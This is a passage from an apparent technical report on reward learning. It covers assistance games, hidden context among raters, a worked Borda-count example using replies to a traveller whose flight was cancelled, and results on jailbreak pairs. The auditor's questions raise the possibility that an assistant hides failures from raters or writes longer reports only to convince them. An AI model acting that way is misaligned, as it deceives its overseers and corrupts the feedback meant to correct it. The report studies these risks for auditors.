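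The first incentive can exist even when both players act optimally. The second disappears if the traveller acts optimally or has a way to tell the assistant what they want. Emmons and colleagues also prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy, taken as a whole, does not interfere, even if individual actions do.

If the person knows the assistant's policy and how the game works, interference makes their beliefs less certain but does not bias them. Real users, however, know neither. Solving these games is also NEXP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. Assistance games are therefore more useful for thinking about what an assistant should reveal than as a practical training method. They show, for instance, that an auditor should not treat every omission as a fault. A short list of flights may serve the traveller better than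 a complete one, but hiding a booking error almost never helps them.

### Unrecorded differences between raters

Even raters who see everything can produce a misleading reward if they differ in ways that nobody recorded. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects the comparisons but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions they followed or a mistake they made. Earlier in this report, combining people's rewards failed because people discounted the future differently. Hidden context causes problems even with single responses, where discounting plays no part.

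The numbers in this example come from a proof in the paper, but the replies are invented. An assistant can give three replies to a traveller whose flight was cancelled. All the raters who value the second reply at 1 are among the 40% who see no value in the first.

| Reply | Value to the raters | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full account of compensation rights | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for the rest | 6 | (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.60 |
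| An offer of the next flight | 3 for 90% of raters, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | (0.4 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.65 |
| An apology | 2 for everyone | 2 | (0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.25 |

The account of rights has by far the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the other replies. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the comparisons ranks the offer first, with a score of about 1.17, compared with 1.03 for the account and 0 for the apology.

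The ranking follows the last column, which is a form of the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for each rival it beats on each ballot. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning always ranks options this way if raters compare all pairs equally often. At the best fit, the model's predicted total wins for each option equal the option's actual total. Suppose option A won more often in total than option B, but the model gave A an equal or lower score. The model would then predict that A does no better than B against any third option and wins at most half of its comparisons with B. A's predicted total could not be higher than B's, so it would not match the actual results, as the best fit requires.

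*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that this rule can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head, and that happens here to the account of rights. The result also depends on which replies the developer includes. Without the apology, the account beats the offer by 60% to 40% and has the higher score. Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who value the account claimed to prefer the apology to the offer, the offer's share of wins would fall from 0.65 to 0.35, and the account would come first.

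Fitting the same comparisons differently would not solve the problem in general, because the comparisons don't show how strongly people feel. Suppose everyone values reply A at 0. In one population, half the raters value reply B at 3 and half at −1. In a second population, half value it at 1 and half at −3. B wins half the comparisons in both populations, but its average value is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that developers should not treat learned scores as average utilities.

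They do show that the two rankings agree if the variation caused by hidden context is independent for each option and follows the same well-behaved distribution. Preference learning then ranks options by average utility. Ordinary rating noise may come close to meeting this condition, but it is far from met when a reply matters greatly to one group and hardly at all to another.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters. They tested it on a dataset in which raters judged some responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The type of request often revealed which standard applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe refusal in 187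 pairs of replies to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

The ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs. A model that estimated a range of scores for each response, and ranked responses by a score near the low end, did so in 13.4%. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. When responses were ranked by the middle of the range, the harmful one ranked higher in 32.1% of pairs, so the benefit came from scoring responses cautiously where there was disagreement. The experiment tested only reward models and did not train an assistant with them.

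Ranking replies by their lowest plausible value makes sense when disagreement is a sign of danger, but it can also suppress replies that a minority needs. For the three replies about the cancelled flight, the lowest plausible values are 0 for the account of rights, 1 for the offer and 2 for the apology, so this method selects the apology, even though it has the lowest average value. Where possible, a developer should record the relevant fact and pass it to the reward model, or train a separate model for each standard.

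### Questions for an auditor

- What can the assistant observe or do that the raters cannot see?
- Does the assistant control any of the raters' information, or does separate software supply it?
- How many outputs that look clean conceal a failure, how many do raters think there are, and has anyone checked since the last round of training?
- Does the assistant take extra steps or write longer reports only to convince raters?
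- Do raters judge before or after they know the consequences, and does anyone follow up people who rejected the assistant's advice?
- Which differences between raters, or between their instructions, affect the comparisons without reaching the reward model?
- Which options did raters compare, and would the ranking change if the developer left one out?
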